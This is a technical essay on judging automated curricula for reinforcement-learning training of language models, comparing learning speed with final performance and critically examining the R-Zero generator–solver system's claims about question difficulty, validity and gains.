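Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate how fast a model learns from the final level it reaches. They tested their models on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps and fitted curves to the results. In one comparison, training with small batches looked better early on but ended lower than training with large ones. Changes to the data curriculum mostly affected speed, but in one experiment, dropping problems the solver already got right at least 90% of the time raised the final level.

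The following procedure applies the same distinction to automated curricula:

1. Before training, fix the checkpoints, the held-out tests and the total budget.
2. Plot every comparison arm against total compute, including the cost of training the generator, writing tasks and discarding failed ones. Rounds are a poor scale because one system's round may cost far more than another's.
3. Compare the slope (points gained per unit of compute), the final level and the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the compute used gives the average score over the run.
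4. Continue for several checkpoints past the apparent peak, to find out whether the score levels off, falls or recovers.
5. Report every checkpoint, including the last, with the spread between repeated runs.

In this invented example, both models start at 40% and reach the same level, but the model trained on new tasks gets there faster than the one trained on seed tasks.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Seed tasks | New tasks | Difference (points) |
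|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 |
| 200 | 50.0% | 56.0% | 6.0 |
| 400 | 56.0% | 58.8% | 2.8 |
| 800 | 58.8% | 59.7% | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 0.2 |

A developer who stopped at 200 GPU-hours would report a 6-point improvement. By 1,600 hours almost none of it remains, because both curves approach 60%. The average score over the whole run is still higher for the model trained on the new tasks, at 58.0% compared with 56.2%, because its score was high for more of the run. The slope alone would be misleading. Between 200 and 400 hours, the seed-task model gains 6 points and the new-task model gains 2.8, but only because the seed-task model has more left to gain.

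The model trained on the new tasks reaches any given score with half the compute, which is an advantage for a developer with a small budget, but the final model is no better. If writing the tasks took 200 GPU-hours, the early advantage would disappear too, since both models would score 56% at a total of 400 hours.

Repeated runs also matter when estimating a curve's final level. Khatri and colleagues found a margin of about 2 points on that estimate across three identical runs. Estimating the level before the curve flattens is even riskier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that curves with and without a ceiling both fitted its training results well, so a good fit doesn't prove that a plateau is coming. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated ceilings only for its smallest models, whose training had begun to level off.

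### Why the best checkpoint is not enough

Reporting only the best checkpoint hides declines and tends to overstate performance. If ten checkpoints have the same true score and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest measured score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A system with more checkpoints has more chances to get a high score by luck.

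Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared *J-Zero*, which trains a judge along with the generator and solver, with two rivals. They stopped each method when its average score on either of two groups of tests began to drop, and reported its best checkpoint, the one before the drop. J-Zero's reported results come from round 10 and the rivals' from round 2. They write that the rivals' scores declined afterwards, but their graph ends each curve at the best checkpoint, so readers can't see how far the scores fell or whether they recovered.

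J-Zero also shows why a comparison should continue for many rounds. A version with a frozen judge did about as well as the full system for the first three rounds, then leveled off. Its final scores were 1.7 points lower than the full system's on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. A three-round study would have shown almost no benefit from training the judge.

Developers who need to release one checkpoint can choose it using separate validation tasks and the same selection rule for every arm. They can then report its held-out score beside the score at the end of the planned budget.

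## Applying the checks to one published system, R-Zero

R-Zero is a generator–solver loop for math that starts with no human-written tasks or answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that its questions become harder over the rounds and that training on them improves a model's reasoning. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and later systems such as R-Diverse build on R-Zero.

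### How the loop works

The generator and the solver start as copies of the same base model. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator writes questions, and the current solver answers each one ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one is p.
2. The generator earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2| for each question, minus a penalty if many questions in the batch have similar wording.
3. After five training steps, the generator writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
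4. A filter keeps the questions for which 3 to 7 of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label.

The generator's reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues aim for p = 1/2 because the training signal is strongest there. But nothing in the loop checks whether training moves the solver towards the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but the solver answers 12 six times and 15 four times. The question earns the generator a reward of 0.8 and passes the filter, and training then moves the solver away from the correct answer.

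### Did the questions get harder?

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 filtered questions from each of three rounds. The starting model (Qwen3-4B-Base) and the solver from each round answered all 600. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that matched GPT-4o's, and the last column gives the percentage of pseudo-labels that matched GPT-4o's answers.

| Questions from | Starting model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Pseudo-labels |
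|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

The main evidence is the second column of solve rates, where a fixed solver's rate falls from 59.0% to 47.0%. The standard error of this 12-point fall is about 5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 22 points. The fall is probably real, but it could be small.

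The starting model's results are weaker evidence. Its solve rate rises from 48.0% to 52.5% and then falls to 44.0%, and the overall drop of 4 points is smaller than its standard error.

The round-1 solver had trained on questions from the round-1 generator. It scored 11 points higher than the starting model on round-1 questions but only 3 points higher on round-3 questions. This shrinking lead, which may have come from practice on round-1 questions, accounts for 8 points of the solver's 12-point drop. The starting model's score dropped by only 4 points.

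The starting model isn't an independent measure of difficulty either, because its answers decided which round-1 questions passed the filter. Every solver in the table trained on at least one of the three question sets or helped to filter one. All four also share an origin with the generator, so the table can't show whether unrelated models would find the later questions harder.

The filter could account for some of the fall. In each round, it keeps questions the current solver is unsure about. If the solver has improved, those questions will tend to be harder for an older solver, even if the generator still writes the same mix. This doesn't affect a claim about the training set, but Huang and colleagues conclude that the generator is making its questions harder. Testing unfiltered questions would separate the filter's effect from the generator's.

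### How marking errors could lower the solve rate

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated GPT-4o's answers as always correct. Part of the fall could therefore come from more GPT-4o mistakes or more broken questions in later rounds.

Suppose 95% of round-1 questions were sound and correctly answered by GPT-4o, and the solver never matched GPT-4o on the rest. If that share fell to 85% by round 3 while the solver's accuracy on such questions stayed the same, the solve rate would fall from 59.0% to 52.8%, about half of the observed drop. A fall to 76% would account for the whole drop.

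Huang and colleagues also had Gemini check the same base model's pseudo-labels on 500 questions, and the results give reason to doubt GPT-4o's marking. Gemini marked 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% as correct in the first three rounds, which is 8 to 14 points lower than GPT-4o's figures. Sampling error alone can't explain gaps this large, so unless the two samples contained different kinds of questions, at least one of the markers was often wrong.

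*Questioning the Questions*, a 2026 follow-up, provides more direct evidence. Li, Huang and colleagues, who include R-Zero's first author, reran R-Zero from the same base model and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, judge whether questions were valid. In samples of 200 unfiltered questions, the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. The invalid questions contradicted themselves, had no solution, were ambiguous or left out information.

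Judging roughly from these figures, invalid questions could account for more than half of the 12-point drop. If validity fell by the same amount each round, about 58% of round-3 questions were valid. If solvers also matched GPT-4o on 30% of invalid questions (an assumed figure), the extra invalid questions alone would lower the solve rate from 59% to 52%, which is 7 of the 12 points. If solvers never matched GPT-4o on invalid questions, the solve rate would fall by 14 points, more than the observed drop.

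The estimate combines two separate runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have rejected some questions that a person would accept. It would be better to have experts audit R-Zero's own questions, and about 100 randomly chosen questions per round would be enough to detect a fall in validity from 76.5% to 58%. Three or four unrelated solvers could then attempt about 400 valid questions per round, and their solve rates would show whether difficulty had risen.

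Huang and colleagues argue instead that the pseudo-labels become less accurate because the solver's majority vote is less reliable on harder questions. That is plausible, and EasyRL's labels did become less accurate on the hardest problems in a fixed pool. Invalid questions also can't be the only cause, because the votes deteriorated on valid questions too. By round 10 of the new run, only 2.06% of R-Zero's majority answers to valid questions were correct. But the solver had become much worse by then, so this decline is not evidence that the questions were harder.

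Li and colleagues found that the filter lowered question quality overall. In round 5, 39.5% of questions were valid before filtering and only 27.6% afterwards. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as an implicit quality control, since widely scattered answers often indicate an ambiguous question. But it also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, and many of these are sound but easy, which is a likely reason for the drop.

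### Does training the generator help?

Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from an untrained generator. In the conference version, that solver averages 45.01 on seven math tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 49.93 for R-Zero.

This 4.9-point gap probably overstates the benefit. The R-Zero score comes after three rounds, while the other arm appears to have had only one, since the ablation study compares it with R-Zero's first round. The preprint gives scores for both rounds, but they differ slightly from those in the conference version. OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra training.

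| Base model | Before training | Untrained generator | R-Zero, round 1 | R-Zero, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.52 |

After one round, R-Zero leads the untrained generator by 3.7 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.5 on Qwen3-8B and less than 1 on each OctoThinker model. The average lead is 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. If scores varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on that average would be about 2.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. R-Zero does lead on all four models, which is somewhat encouraging.

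Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, ran both arms for three rounds. Their scores use the same seven tests.

| Base model | Before training | Untrained generator, round 3 | R-Zero, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.63 | 45.68 | 45.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.13 | 51.78 | 52.88 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.42 | 27.50 | 25.94 |

With equal numbers of rounds, the trained generator's advantage nearly disappears. On the two Qwen models, R-Zero led after every round, but by only 0.6 points on average. On OctoThinker-3B it was behind, entirely because of a low score on one test, the AMC.

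This comparison also has limitations. For Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's solver had about 4,000 filtered training questions per round, while the other solver had about 1,000. But Deng and colleagues gave the untrained generator one of eight math topics with each request, which may have made its questions more varied. They also report only one run per arm. Still, the results suggest that most of R-Zero's gain comes simply from training on generated questions, and that a plain prompt can produce questions nearly as useful as R-Zero's.

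The ablations in the original paper are also single runs on Qwen3-4B after one round. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the math average by 2.3 points. Removing the filter lowered it by 0.7 points, which is far too small a difference to interpret. Removing the filter also lowered performance on general reasoning tests by 6.2 points, so the filter may help there despite raising the share of invalid questions.

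### Uneven gains and inconsistent figures

R-Zero did not help on some tests, which the averages do not show. On Qwen3-4B, three rounds raised the AMC score from 45.70 to 57.27, but the AIME 2025 score fell from 6.15 to 4.27. The AIME 2025 score also fell in the conference version, from 10.3 to 9.6. On OctoThinker-8B, R-Zero did no better than the untrained generator on four of the seven tests.

Some of the reported figures don't match. The abstract of the conference version (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning for Qwen3-4B, but the results table shows a rise from 26.34 to 31.15, or 4.81 points. An appendix lists a much lower starting score on MMLU-Pro, one of the three tests (37.38 instead of 50.58), and with that score the gain would be 9.2 points. For Qwen3-8B, the text gives a rise in math from 49.18 to 54.69, while the table gives 48.64 to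 53.72.

The preprint has a similar problem with the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The seven math scores it lists for that model average 39.5, but the average printed beside them is 42.58. Replacing two of the scores with those in the conference appendix gives the printed average.

These look like leftovers from repeated evaluations, and none of them reverses a result. But the starting score has a large effect on the size of the gain, as the later runs on Qwen3-4B also show:

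| Study | Before training | After three rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 42.58 | 49.07 | 6.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 46.17 | 49.10 | 2.9 |
| Deng and colleagues | 43.63 | 45.93 | 2.3 |

Li and colleagues reproduced R-Zero's final score almost exactly, but their starting score was 3.6 points higher than R-Zero's. The studies used different models to mark the answers, which may explain some of the difference. Base models can also lose marks by putting a correct answer in the wrong format, and training usually fixes that quickly. Whatever the cause, a gain of 2 to 3 points is a safer estimate for this model than 6.5.

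### The decline after three rounds

Huang and colleagues kept training past the peak and reported that Qwen3-4B's math average dropped from 49.07 to 46.52 in round 4. Smaller models declined sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in round 1. Huang told VentureBeat that the work was a proof of concept and acknowledged that falling label accuracy was a fundamental problem.

Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were correct. They suggest that training only on self-generated data reduces diversity and amplifies a model's biases.

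The comparison between sizes is weak evidence against label errors as a cause, though. Label accuracy was similar for all the sizes in each round, so the larger model may just be less affected by the errors. In another experiment, where one model played both roles, labels were 8 to 16 points less accurate than the standard system's, and math scores were lower in every round. This is consistent with wrong labels doing harm, although sharing one model could also lower scores in other ways.

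In the ten-round rerun by Li and colleagues, R-Zero's average peaked at 49.10 in round 3 and fell to 34.60 by round 10, below the starting model's 46.17.

To test whether invalid questions contribute, Li and colleagues trained the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.91, while the model trained on the unrepaired set finished at 46.54, barely above its starting score. The comparison is well matched, but with only one run per set, the 3.4-point difference could be partly due to chance.

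The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the sampled training questions in round 1 and 69% in round 5. R-Zero's repetition penalty, which compares only wording, split the most common type in round 5 into 22 separate groups.

Li and colleagues then added checks for validity and repetition to the loop. With both checks, the average reached 51.92 in round 10. The system still collapsed without the validity check but declined only mildly without the repetition check, so invalid questions seem to be the more important cause of the collapse. However, the repaired system no longer starts from zero data, because the solver first learns to recognize invalid questions from examples labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol.

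### Verdicts on the four claims

R-Zero does not test whether its questions look harder. It prompts its generator to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but neither people nor a judge rated the difficulty of the results.

R-Zero's own solvers probably do fail later questions more often, but this is unproven for other solvers. The round-1 solver matched GPT-4o's answers less often on later questions. Broken questions could account for more than half of that drop, and the solver's practice on the early questions may have added to it. The evidence doesn't establish that the underlying problems became harder.

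The rerun contradicts the claim that the questions are better made. Validity roughly halved over five rounds, and the filter made it worse. Huang and colleagues never claimed that quality rose, and they reported the falling label accuracy themselves.

Training on R-Zero's generated questions improves the model for about three rounds, compared with no training. Three research groups found gains over the starting model. The evidence that a trained generator writes better questions than an untrained one is weak, and the advantage is probably small. Nobody has trained fresh copies of the base model on equal numbers of round-1 and round-3 questions, which would directly test whether the later questions improve the model more.
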